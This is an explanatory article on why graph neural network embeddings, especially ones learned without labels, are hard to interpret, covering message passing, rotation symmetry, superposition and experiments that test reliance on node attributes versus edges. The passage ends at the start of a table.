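# Why graph neural network representations are hard to interpret, and how to find which inputs they rely on

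## Graph neural networks and embeddings learned without labels

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. The network turns each node, or the whole graph, into a list of numbers called an embedding or representation, which other programs then use as input. In *Augment to Interpret*, Scafarto, Ciortan and colleagues (2023) asked, "What input features do GNNs focus on when generating representations?" An input feature is any part of the input that could influence the embedding, whether a node, an edge or a value attached to a node. The question is hard to answer for any GNN, and harder for one that learned without labels, because such a network makes no prediction that an explanation could start from.

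A graph consists of a set of nodes $V$, a set of edges $E$ and usually a table $X$ with one row of attributes per node. A node attribute is a value that comes with the data. Cora, a widely used citation dataset, has 2,708 documents as nodes, 5,429 citation links as edges, and 1,433 attributes per document, each recording whether a certain word occurs in the document. Every document also belongs to one of seven classes. A structural property is a quantity that one can compute from the edges alone, such as a node's degree (its number of neighbours). Structural properties are not in $X$, but a GNN may still learn them.

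### Message passing

Nearly all GNNs compute embeddings by message passing, a repeated step in which each node updates its numbers from those of its neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wrote down a general form that covered at least eight earlier models:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v), \qquad \text{where } m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv})$$

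Here $h_v$ is node $v$'s vector before the step, and $h_v^{\text{new}}$ is its vector afterwards. Before the first step, $h_v$ is the node's list of attributes. $N(v)$ is the set of the node's neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ describes the edge between $u$ and $v$, for example by giving the type of a chemical bond. The function $M$ computes a message from each neighbour, the sum combines the messages into $m_v$, and $U$ merges $m_v$ with the node's own vector. Training sets the numbers inside $M$ and $U$, which are the same for every node but may differ between steps. Many models replace the sum with a mean or a maximum. Any function that combines the messages works if it ignores their order, since a node's neighbours have no natural order.

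One layer is small enough to work by hand. Take three papers, A, B and C, with a link between A and B and another between B and C. Two attributes record whether the words "graph" and "protein" occur. Paper A contains only "graph", so its attributes are (1, 0); B and C contain only "protein", so theirs are (0, 1). A simple update rule, which Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, give as one of several options, averages a node's vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the average by a weight matrix $W$ and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

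$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(W \cdot \text{mean}(\{h_v\} \cup \{h_u : u \in N(v)\})\big), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$W$ is normally learned in training, but these values are invented for the example. We use ReLU for $\sigma$, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Node | Attributes | Average with neighbours | After $W$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
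| A | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.33, 0.67) | (1.67, 0) | (1.67, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |

B and C started with identical attributes and now differ, because B has A as a neighbour and C does not. So far C has had no influence on A. In a second layer, A averages its vector with B's, which already includes a contribution from C. With the same $W$, A ends at about (2.08, 2.92). If C had contained "graph" instead of "protein", A would have ended at about (2.92, 2.08), although no edge joins A and C. In general, $L$ layers let information travel $L$ edges. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "computation graph" for the part of the graph within this reach of a node, together with the paths the messages take, and nothing outside it can affect the node's embedding.

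Four architectures recur in work on explaining embeddings, and they differ mostly in how they weight and combine neighbours' vectors.

- The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced, gives each neighbour a fixed weight of $1/\sqrt{d_v d_w}$, where $d$ counts a node's neighbours plus the node itself; A would take B's vector with weight 0.41, against 0.5 in the plain average.
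- The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, computes the weight of each neighbour from the two nodes' current vectors with a learned function, then scales the weights so that they add up to one.
- GraphSAGE, the main proposal of Hamilton and colleagues, draws a fixed-size random sample of the neighbours and places their combined vector next to the node's own vector, where the simple rule above blends the two.
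- The graph isomorphism network (GIN), as Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes it, adds the neighbours' vectors without averaging and passes the total through a small neural network, so that twenty identical neighbours give a different result from two.

Some tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic, need one embedding for a whole graph. Pooling produces it by combining the node embeddings, again with a function that ignores their order. The three vectors in the last column of the table average to (1.72, 0.17) and sum to (5.17, 0.5). The sum also grows with the number of nodes. Researchers have built pooling methods that learn to merge nodes into clusters in stages, but Bahi finds a plain sum or mean hard to beat on many benchmarks.

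### Training with and without labels

In supervised training the network learns from examples with known answers. Kipf and Welling trained a two-layer GCN on Cora with 20 labelled documents per class, 140 in all, while the attributes and links of every document were available to it. The last layer gives each document $l$ a probability $Z_{lf}$ for each class $f$, and training lowers the cross-entropy

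$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l \in \text{labelled}} \sum_{f} Y_{lf} \ln Z_{lf}$$

where $Y_{lf}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss is small when the network gives the true classes high probability. The vectors in the layer before the output can serve as embeddings, and the labels have shaped them for one purpose.

Labels are often scarce or expensive, and unsupervised training does not need them. *Evaluating Loss Functions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes its usual aim as summarising a graph in compact vectors, or embeddings, that are useful for many downstream tasks, which are later jobs such as classification or clustering that take the embeddings as input. The training signal has to come from the graph itself. Hamilton and colleagues, for instance, take short random walks along the edges. Their loss falls when nodes near each other on a walk have similar embeddings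 and when randomly drawn pairs have dissimilar ones.

Contrastive training, now a common choice, works with altered copies. For each graph in a batch of $N$, one makes two views, typically by deleting or down-weighting some of its edges, and embeds both. Training then pulls the two views of the same graph together and pushes the views of different graphs apart. Write $z_{1i}$ and $z_{2i}$ for the embeddings of the two views of graph $i$, each scaled to length one. The version that Scafarto and colleagues use, which comes from earlier work on images, is

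$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\log \ell_i(Z_1, Z_2) + \log \ell_i(Z_2, Z_1)\Big)$$

$$\ell_i(Z_1, Z_2) = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_{1i}, z_{2i})/\beta)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\exp(\text{sim}(z_{1i}, z_{2k})/\beta) + \mathbb{1}[k \neq i]\exp(\text{sim}(z_{1i}, z_{1k})/\beta)\Big)}$$

The function sim measures similarity, for example by the dot product, and $\mathbb{1}[k \neq i]$ is 1 when $k$ differs from $i$ and 0 otherwise, which stops a view from being compared with itself. The numerator is the similarity of the matching pair. The denominator is the numerator plus the similarity of view $z_{1i}$ to both views of every other graph. When the matching pair is much closer than all the rest, $\ell_i$ approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero. The temperature $\beta$ is 0.07 here, small enough that slight differences in similarity change $\ell_i$ a lot. Suppose the batch holds two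 graphs and the matching views have similarity 0.9. If the similarity to both views of the other graph is also 0.9, $\ell_i$ is one third and its contribution to the loss, $-\log \ell_i$, is 1.10. If that similarity falls to 0.7, $\ell_i$ rises to 0.90 and the contribution drops to 0.11.

A version for node embeddings pulls together the two embeddings of the same node from two views of a graph and pushes the embeddings of different nodes apart.

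This formula doesn't specify which properties the embedding should record. Any information that survives the alterations and distinguishes one graph from another lowers the loss, so the choice of alteration helps determine what the embedding records, much as labels do in supervised training. Bahi judges that this choice matters more than the choice of loss, and notes that an alteration that helps on one graph can destroy the signal on another. Unsupervised training therefore still favors some properties over others. *Evaluating Loss Functions for Graph Neural Networks* describes the same tension between the goal of embeddings that suit any task and the practical decisions involved in building a model.

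Some embedding methods don't use a GNN. The best known is probably node2vec, which Papanikou and Pitoura (2026) include among the methods they explain in *TACENR*. It simulates random walks on the graph and learns a vector for each node from them. It doesn't use node attributes, so part of the 2023 question can be answered for node2vec without an experiment. A GNN that receives both attributes and edges could rely on either or both, so knowing its inputs isn't enough to answer the question.

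### Why missing labels change the problem

Most methods for explaining a neural network score each input by its influence on a single number whose meaning is known. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of an idealised prostate cancer model with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and without it. A doctor can ask which patient data influenced either output, or the difference between them, which is the effect of treatment. In an embedding of 64 coordinates, nobody knows what each coordinate measures, so there is no principled reason to explain one rather than another. Explaining all 64 would produce 64 sets of scores with no rule for combining them.

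When sim is the dot product, the contrastive loss also gives no individual coordinate a meaning. The loss depends on the embeddings only through their dot products, which stay the same if all the embeddings are rotated together. The rotated embeddings would therefore have the same loss, even though each coordinate would be a mixture of the old ones. Hamilton and colleagues point out that many older embedding methods have this freedom and that their embedding spaces can drift after retraining. A GNN may have less of it because its architecture restricts the embeddings it can produce. After a ReLU, for example, no coordinate is negative.

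Researchers have been slow to develop methods that explain embeddings rather than predicted labels. In *Towards Explanation for Unsupervised Graph-Level Representation Learning*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) knew of no earlier work on explaining unsupervised graph embeddings from GNNs. Four years later, Papanikou and Pitoura still called explaining node embeddings underexplored. Their comparison of explanation methods for graphs has fifteen entries. Ten explain a predicted label, three explain a single coordinate of an embedding, and only two, including their own, explain an embedding as a whole.

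The gap matters because people reuse embeddings. Hamilton and colleagues envisioned one system supplying node embeddings to many applications, as a service or from a fixed store. If those embeddings leave out an important attribute, or depend on a chance pattern in the training data, every application inherits the defect, and the applications' developers may never have seen the original graph. Zheng and colleagues call it hazardous to use such opaque embeddings directly for high-stakes decisions. They base this on that opacity and do not measure how often defects carry over to applications.

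The damage a fault does also varies by task, because a downstream model can give little weight to the coordinates that carry it. *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (2022) presents a method that finds which coordinates matter to a given downstream model and then traces them back to the graph, so the same embedding model can have different explanations for different tasks. This method requires a downstream model, which whoever trains the embeddings may not have yet.

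### What an embedding contains, what the network uses and what an explanation reports

These are easy to confuse, but the three-paper example shows that a network can use an input that cannot be recovered from the embedding. After one layer, A's embedding is (1.5, 0.5). Anyone who knows $W$ can work back to the average (0.5, 0.5) and conclude that each word occurs in exactly one of the papers A and B. They can't tell which paper has which word, because A's embedding would be the same if A and B swapped attributes. Yet the network did use A's own attributes, in the sense that changing them alone changes the result. Removing "graph" from A changes its embedding to (1, 0).

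A GNN trained on Cora without labels never receives the documents' classes. Researchers commonly judge such embeddings by training a simple classifier on them, as Scafarto and colleagues do with a linear model. Good accuracy shows that the embeddings contain information about the class. That information must come from words and links that correlate with the class, but accuracy alone doesn't show which ones the network used.

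An explanation is separate from the embedding it describes, and the method that produces it can get it wrong. For example, a method might give the reasonable-sounding explanation that A's embedding comes from the word "graph" in A, but this leaves out B, which supplied half of the average.

Explanations come mainly from post hoc methods and self-explaining models. A post hoc method is a separate procedure applied to a network after training. For example, GNNExplainer, developed by Ying and colleagues, takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions, then searches for a small subgraph and a few node attributes that preserve the prediction. A self-explaining model selects part of its input as the explanation and computes its output from that part. INGENIOUS, developed by Scafarto and colleagues, is a model of this kind.

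For either type, faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model actually uses. Scafarto and colleagues assess it by correctness (how accurately the explanation describes the model's behaviour) and completeness (how much of that behaviour it covers). The explanation that credits A's embedding to the word "graph" in A is correct, since that word does affect the result, but incomplete.

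## How message passing obscures the role of each input

A reader can trace an embedding back to its inputs by hand when the graph has only three papers and two words. This isn't possible in a graph of ordinary size, partly because there are so many inputs and partly because message passing combines them.

### How fast the input grows

Suppose that every node has ten neighbours and that there are no cycles among the nodes within three steps of the one being embedded. After one layer, the embedding depends on that node and its ten neighbours. A second layer adds the nine other neighbours of each of those ten, for a total of 1 + 10 + 90 = 101 nodes. If each node has 1,433 attributes, as in Cora, the embedding then depends on 144,733 attribute values and 100 edges. A third layer raises the total to 911 nodes and about 1.3 million attribute values.

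Cora is sparser. Its documents have about four neighbours on average, so the same calculation gives 17 nodes and 24,361 values for two layers. Most of those values are zeros, but they are still inputs, because the absence of a word can matter. In graphs where a few nodes have thousands of neighbours, two layers can take in a large part of the graph. Hamilton and colleagues limited this growth by sampling 25 neighbours at one layer and 10 at the other, so that at most 250 nodes enter at distance two. Because the samples are random, a node's embedding can change between runs, and an explanation of it strictly applies to one sample.

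Testing 101 nodes one at a time is easy, but testing every combination of them would take $2^{101}$ runs of the network, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, reduced this number by skipping any combination that doesn't fit within a single node's computation graph. For a molecule of 30 atoms, their method needed 7,693 runs instead of about a billion. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood, so an exact answer remains infeasible for 101-node neighbourhoods.

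### Different inputs, same embedding

Message passing also discards information. If a node's three neighbours have the values (1, 0, 2) or (1, 1, 1), their average is 1 in both cases, so no later layer can distinguish the two. As in the three-paper example, nobody can recover the original values from the result.

A plain sum does no better here, since both cases give 3. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu et al., 2018) proved that a sum can preserve which values occur and how often if the network first applies a suitable function to each value, the set of possible values is countable, and the number of neighbours is bounded. In this example, recoding 0, 1 and 2 as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is enough. The sums are then (1, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 0), which count how often each value occurs. Averaging the recoded values also separates these two cases, but it preserves only proportions,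 so it gives the same result for (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0, 0, 2, 2). Taking the maximum preserves only which values occur, so it gives the same result for (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 2, 2). This analysis led to the GIN architecture, which uses sums.

Even a network that loses nothing when it combines neighbours can't tell all graphs apart. The standard yardstick is the Weisfeiler-Leman test, an older procedure for checking whether two graphs have the same wiring. It gives every node the same colour and then recolours all the nodes repeatedly. In the notation of *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025), slightly simplified, the rule is

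$$c_v^{\text{new}} = \text{Hash}\big(c_v, \{\{c_u : u \in N(v)\}\}\big)$$

The double braces denote a collection that may contain repeats, and Hash assigns a different colour to each different combination. If the colour counts of two graphs ever differ, the graphs have different structures. Xu and colleagues proved that a message-passing network can give two graphs different embeddings only if this test distinguishes them. A network with enough layers, whose steps lose no information, can distinguish every pair of graphs that the test can. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* also proves that GNNs and the test can distinguish the same graphs.

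Two separate triangles and a single ring of six nodes illustrate the limit. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so all twelve nodes have the same colour in every round. Without attributes, no message-passing network can give the two graphs different embeddings, so neither embedding can record whether its graph contains a triangle. Bahi adds that such networks can't count triangles or longer cycles and can't distinguish some chemically different molecules. If an explainer highlights a triangle in a graph like this, the network may well be using those three edges, but it can't be using the fact that they form a triangle.

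How much this limit matters depends on the data. According to *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026), the test separates most pairs of graphs whose nodes are connected differently. It also starts from distinct colours when the nodes have distinct attributes. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) therefore describes the limit as much less important in its field, where nodes have masses, positions and velocities. Developers can also get past the limit with methods that Bahi describes, such as attaching position codes or random numbers to the nodes. These additions are also inputs, so an explanation has to account for them.

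The Weisfeiler-Leman limit concerns which graphs a network could tell apart, not what its embeddings record. *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?* (Nikolentzos, Chatzianastasis and Vazirgiannis, 2023) gave an early result on what they record. It analysed four architectures, giving every node the same attribute, the number 1, so that only the edges could make a difference. Two of the architectures, GAT and an averaging network called DGCNN, give every node in every graph the same embedding. At every layer, the weights on the incoming vectors add up to one, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the embeddings contain no information about the edges.

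In the other two, GCN and GIN, the embeddings depend on walks. A walk of length $k$ is a sequence of $k$ steps along edges that may revisit nodes. For a version of GIN that weights a node's own vector the same as a neighbour's, and with the constant (bias) terms in its layers ignored, Nikolentzos and colleagues proved that

$$\lVert h_v^{(k)} - h_u^{(k)} \rVert \le \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{k} L_i\Big)\, \lvert w_v^{(k)} - w_u^{(k)} \rvert$$

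Here $w_v^{(k)}$ is the number of walks of length $k$ that start at $v$, and $L_i$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$'s neural network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If equally many walks start at two nodes, the right-hand side is zero and the nodes have identical embeddings, even if their surroundings are very different. A similar bound holds for GCN, except that each walk counts for less when it passes through nodes with many neighbours.

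Two nodes with different numbers of neighbours can have the same second-layer embedding. In a GIN, each layer adds a node's own vector to those of its neighbours. If every node starts with the value 1, the centre of a star with three leaves has 4 after one round of adding and each leaf has 2, so the centre has 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 after the second round. A node whose only neighbour has seven neighbours in all has 2 after the first round and its neighbour has 8, so it also has 10 after the second. The first-layer embeddings of the two nodes can differ, so a model that keeps the outputs of all its layers can preserve the distinction.

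Nodes with different walk counts could still have similar embeddings, because the bound works in only one direction. But in experiments on two graph classification datasets, the distances between third-layer GIN embeddings correlated perfectly with the differences in walk counts when the network had no bias terms, and at 0.99 when it had them. The assumption of identical attributes is a bigger restriction. Nikolentzos and colleagues extended the result to attribute vectors that all point in the same direction, such as a single number giving the node's degree. The result doesn't cover Cora's lists of words, which point in many directions.

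Walk counts also explain why an input within reach may have almost no influence, a problem known as oversquashing. Nikolentzos and colleagues used one edge to join a small tree to a group of nodes that were all linked to one another. They then changed the value of one leaf and trained GIN to detect the change from the embedding of a node four steps away. If the group has ten nodes, more than 6,500 walks of length four start at that node, and only one ends at the leaf. The network did badly when the change was small, and it classified every test graph correctly only when the leaf's value, which started at 1, had changed by 80 or more. Widening the hidden layers beyond 64 coordinates didn't help. The number of nodes within reach is therefore only an upper limit on how many the network uses.

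### Edges and attributes act together

A node's attribute can affect another node only through the edges that carry it. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) organises more than 200 architectures around one equation. In the linear case, the equation's central term is a product $P\Psi$. The matrix $P$ comes from the edges and determines where information moves and with what weight. $\Psi$ is the information that moves, which the first layer computes from the attributes. The product is zero if either factor is zero.

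Two nodes, $u$ and $v$, are enough to show the difficulty this causes. Let $a$ be 1 if an edge joins $u$ to $v$, let $x$ be 1 if $u$ contains a certain word, and let each be 0 otherwise. Let $v$'s new value be $ax$.

| | Word absent | Word present |
|---|---|---|
| No edge | 0 | 0 |
| Edge | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the edge ($a$) and the word ($x$) are both present, and an explainer scores each by removing it. Either removal lowers the value from 1 to 0, so both inputs score 1, and the scores add up to twice the value being explained. An explainer that starts with neither input and adds each one alone scores both 0. The Shapley value, a widely used compromise from game theory, averages each input's contribution over the two orders of adding them, which gives each a score of one half. These scores have the right total, but a network that computed $0.5a + 0.5x$ would get the same ones, even though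 the word would matter there without the edge.

To tell the two networks apart, one has to measure the joint effect. Write $f(a, x)$ for the value of $v$. The interaction between the edge and the word is

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This is 1 for the product and 0 for the sum. Muschalik and colleagues compute the same quantity for pairs of nodes and extend it to larger groups. The interaction can also be negative, which indicates redundancy. If $v$ takes the maximum over two neighbours that both contain the word, the interaction between them is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Removing the word from just one neighbour doesn't change $v$, so a removal test would give both neighbours a score of zero even though $v$'s value comes entirely from them.

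In a molecule that a trained GNN correctly classified as mutagenic, Muschalik and colleagues found that the largest contributions came from interactions along the bonds of the NO₂ groups, not from the nitrogen atom alone. In another molecule, the largest positive contribution came from the six carbon atoms of a benzene ring taken together. Their method replaces a node's attributes with the graph's average and leaves the edges in place, so it measures how nodes interact but doesn't separate an attribute's effect from that of the edge that carries it. The method also requires a linear output layer. When they put a small nonlinear network after pooling, interactions appeared between nodes too far apart to exchange messages.

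In GAT, one can't treat a message and its attention weight as separate factors. Changing a word changes both, and the change in attention weight also changes the weights of the other neighbours.

When nodes have attributes, the effect of removing a whole node similarly combines the loss of what it contains with the loss of what passes through it. Nikolentzos and colleagues tested a graph in which one node connected two parts. Removing it cut the number of six-step walks starting at a chosen node from 603 to 64, and moved the chosen node's embedding by 0.0162 on average across ten untrained networks. Removing a less critical node moved the embedding by 0.0026. No attributes distinguished the nodes in this graph, so the difference came entirely from position.

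### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

Suppose now that an explainer had solved all these problems and could trace any number in an embedding back to its inputs. It would still be unclear which number to trace, because a loss built on dot products stays the same when all the embeddings rotate together. To see why, put the embeddings into a matrix $Z$, one row per node, so that $ZZ^\top$ contains all their dot products. Rotating every embedding replaces $Z$ with $ZQ^\top$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Then

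$$(ZQ^\top)(ZQ^\top)^\top = ZQ^\top Q Z^\top = ZZ^\top$$

For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99), whose dot product is also 0.6. The first coordinate of the second embedding changes from 0.6 to −0.14, but the loss stays the same.

A downstream task doesn't determine the embeddings' coordinates either. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves that rotating both the embeddings $Z$ and a linear model's weights $w$ by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$ leaves the predictions unchanged, because $(ZQ^\top)(Qw) = Zw$. It concludes that interpretation should not rest on specific coordinate values.

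This matters in practice for methods such as node2vec, which learn each node's vector directly. Hamilton and colleagues point out that training such a method separately on two graphs produces two sets of embeddings that are arbitrarily rotated relative to each other, so a classifier trained on the first set is close to useless on the second. *Creating generalizable downstream graph models with random projections* (2023) addresses this by passing only dot products to the downstream model.

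In a GNN the symmetry holds only if the network can produce the rotated embeddings. If its last operation is multiplication by a weight matrix $W$, it can, because $QW$ is also a possible weight matrix. A final ReLU rules out most rotations because it never outputs negative numbers, such as the −0.14 in the rotation above, although the coordinates could still be swapped. The usual penalty on the squared size of the weights doesn't break the symmetry, since a rotation leaves that size unchanged.

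Breaking the symmetry fixes the axes but does not make them meaningful to a person. Some methods, such as *DINE* (2023), add further constraints to try to make them meaningful. Without such constraints, it makes more sense to look for directions than for coordinates, because rotation preserves the angles between directions.

### Several concepts in overlapping directions

Directions would be easy to interpret if every concept had its own, at right angles to all the others, but a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 such directions. A network may represent more concepts than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes superposition from the effect of a rotation. After a 45-degree rotation, each of two coordinates responds to two concepts, but the concepts' directions are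 still at right angles. Rotating them back therefore separates the concepts completely, whereas no rotation can remove the overlap in superposition.

Their smallest example stores two concepts in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each $f$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. A positive $h$ means the first concept is present, and a negative $h$ means the second is. This method fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens in one case in 400 if each is present 5% of the time, independently of the other. It then explains about 95% of the variation in each concept. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the concepts are. Probes, the simple models that researchers train to predict a property from embeddings, are often linear, so they could miss much of what an embedding contains.

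Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, carried out what they believe is the first systematic study of the subject in GNNs. They used small artificial datasets in which the relevant concepts were known in advance. They trained GCN, GIN and GAT networks with labels, so their results bear only indirectly on embeddings learned without them. To find a concept's direction, they fitted a linear probe or averaged the embeddings of a class. They then computed a superposition index,

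$$\text{SI} = \frac{\text{number of concepts learned}}{\exp\big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\big)}$$

where the $p_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of concept directions, scaled to add up to one. The denominator estimates how many dimensions the directions effectively occupy. Four concepts at right angles give an index of 1, and four that nearly coincide give an index close to 4. A second measure compares the angles between directions with the best possible arrangement and with a random one. Neither measure changes under rotation.

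To study width, Pertl and colleagues used chains of 20 nodes, most of which had one of 16 types. The network had to report each type that occurred on two adjacent nodes. As they widened the last hidden layer, the overlap between concept directions fell, rose near 16 coordinates, and then fell again. They attribute the first fall to the network spreading its existing directions apart. Near 16, they think, the extra width goes into forming directions for further concepts, and the spreading resumes once those exist. In the widest networks, the graph embeddings came close to the best possible arrangement, but the node embeddings often overlapped about as much as random directions, or more. Pertl and colleagues infer that the network's final steps separate concepts that the node embeddings leave mixed.

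The effect of graph topology also appeared in a second dataset, where a node's only attribute was its degree. One label required both a triangle and a six-node ring, and the other required both a square and a five-node ring. The networks could detect these shapes despite the Weisfeiler-Leman limit because each ring was attached to the rest of the graph at a single node, so the surroundings of its other nodes depended on the ring's length. The representations had 16 coordinates, more than enough to give each of the four shapes a separate direction, but the networks often failed to do so over 250 training runs per architecture. The table gives the share of runs in which at least two shapes had nearly the same or nearly opposite directions (an absolute cosine above 0.9).

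| Network | Pooling | Node embeddings | Graph embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | mean | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GCN | maximum | 78.8% | 20.2% |
| GIN | mean | 44.4% | 1.1% |
| GIN | maximum | 41.2% | 9.2% |
| GAT | mean | 64.1% | 10.0% |
| GAT | maximum | 63.0% | 12.2% |

The pairs that merged most often were triangles with squares and five-node with six-node rings. Pertl and colleagues trace this to shared walks. If one ignores the nonlinear functions, a network with $L$ layers combines the attributes that walks of up to $L$ steps reach, so detectors for rings of similar length have to reuse many of the same short walks. Widening the network wouldn't remove that cause. Merging also makes it harder to say that a network "uses triangles" if the direction that responds to triangles responds almost equally to squares.

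Pooling can also break the rotation symmetry. Pertl and colleagues tested a family of pooling functions that ranges from the mean, at $p = 1$, to the maximum, as $p$ approaches infinity. During training, the update that reaches a node's coordinate $x$ is roughly proportional to $|x|^{p-1}$. With the mean, this factor is the same for every coordinate, so no axis is special. With higher $p$, large coordinates get larger updates, which gradually pushes concepts onto individual axes. Pertl and colleagues therefore recommend values of $p$ above 1 to make the coordinates of graph embeddings more readable. This recommendation calls for caution because, in the table, maximum pooling reduced merging in the node embeddings of all three architectures but increased it in the graph embeddings of GIN and GAT.

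In some training runs, the graph embeddings did not use all the available dimensions. They stayed in a space with fewer dimensions than there were concepts, so the concepts had to overlap. One cause is the final ReLU. If a coordinate is negative for every graph, ReLU sets it to zero for all of them and that dimension is lost. Pertl and colleagues saw this more often in GIN and in networks with narrow last layers, and much less often when they used a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Accuracy could remain high in the affected runs, so it was not a reliable way to detect the problem.

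## When graph neural networks use node attributes, edges or both

One can learn something about what a network relies on, without interpreting any of its coordinates, by removing the attributes or the edges, or replacing them with noise, and measuring how much worse the results get. Researchers have run many such experiments, but they support three different claims that are easy to confuse. "Words alone predict Cora's classes" is a claim about a dataset, and one can establish it with a model that never receives the links. "GCNs tend to use links" is a claim about an architecture, and supporting it takes many trained networks. "This GCN uses links" is a claim about one trained network, and the direct test is to change the links and run the same network again without retraining it.

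### What attributes or edges achieve alone

Faber, Lu and Wattenhofer (2021) made an early systematic comparison in *Should Graph Neural Networks Use Features, Edges, Or Both?* Their attribute-only model is an ordinary three-layer neural network that receives no edges. Their edge-only model is a GNN in which every node's input attributes are all set to one. They trained each model 100 times from different random starting points. They counted a prediction as solved if a model's runs got it right more often than random guessing would explain, at a 99.9% confidence level.

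This threshold is lower than it sounds. Random guessing among Cora's seven classes is right in about 14 of 100 runs, and 27 correct runs are enough to pass a one-sided test. With two classes, passing takes 66 correct runs.

Let $P$ be the set of all predictions, $S_X$ the ones that the attribute-only model solves and $S_E$ the ones that the edge-only model solves. Then

$$\text{FandE} = \frac{|S_X \cap S_E|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{ForE} = \frac{|S_X \cup S_E|}{|P|}$$

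A high ForE means that most of the dataset doesn't require a GNN. Another set of ratios, called GaP, measures how much of $S_X$, $S_E$ and the unsolved remainder a GNN solves.

| Dataset | Attributes alone | Edges alone | Solved by each (FandE) | Solved by at least one (ForE) | Best GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 58.6% | 34.6% | 19.2% | 74.0% | 82.8% |
| Amazon Computers | 65.2% | 39.1% | 23.5% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
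| MAG-CS (co-authorship) | 92.4% | 13.6% | 12.9% | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| Enzymes | 40.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 53.3% | 65.0% |
| Proteins | 60.7% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 64.3% | 61.6% |
| Reddit-B | 76.0% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 77.5% | 77.0% |

Edges are hardly needed for predictions on MAG-CS. On Cora, combining attributes and edges helped, since a GCN correctly classified 70.4% of the documents that both the attribute-only and edge-only models got wrong. But on Citeseer, another citation dataset, a GCN correctly classified only 64.6% of the documents that the edge-only model got right.

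The last three rows are graph classification tasks, and on most such datasets the GNN had no clear advantage. On Proteins and Reddit-B, the edge-only model solved every graph that the attribute-only model did. Faber and colleagues infer that some graphs are easy to classify from either edges or attributes alone. The overlap could also arise if both models always guessed the largest class, because they would then classify the same graphs correctly.

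The edge-only figures probably understate how much edges can contribute. Nikolentzos and colleagues showed that when all nodes start out identical, a GCN or GIN can learn little beyond walk counts and a GAT learns nothing. Giving the nodes random attributes works much better. In *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help*, Subedi, Kerstetter and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer GCN on Amazon Computers, where nodes are products and edges join products that customers buy together. It scored 0.853 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight. When they replaced all 767 attributes with random noise and retrained the GCN, it scored 0.859. Logistic regression, which ignores edges, fell from 0.833 to 0.079 after the same replacement.

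Noise probably beats a column of ones because 767 random numbers almost uniquely identify a node. Two products then get similar averages if they have many neighbours in common, and different averages if they don't. About 78% of the edges join products of the same category, so a product's neighbours are a good guide to its category.

The GCN trained on noise shows that the edges are sufficient, but it is a different network from the one trained on words. Logistic regression's 0.833 shows that the words are nearly sufficient too, so the original network could have relied on either. Subedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that structure alone drives the GCN's predictions on this dataset. The same ambiguity affects other popular datasets. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports respectable accuracy on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and two Amazon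 datasets, both without a graph and with noise in place of attributes.

Using edges can also lower accuracy. *When Do We Need Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification?* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2022) compared an attribute-only network with three GNNs on 14 datasets. The table below lists four that show the range of results. Edge homophily is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, and the other columns give accuracy in per cent.

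| Dataset | Edge homophily | Attributes only | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
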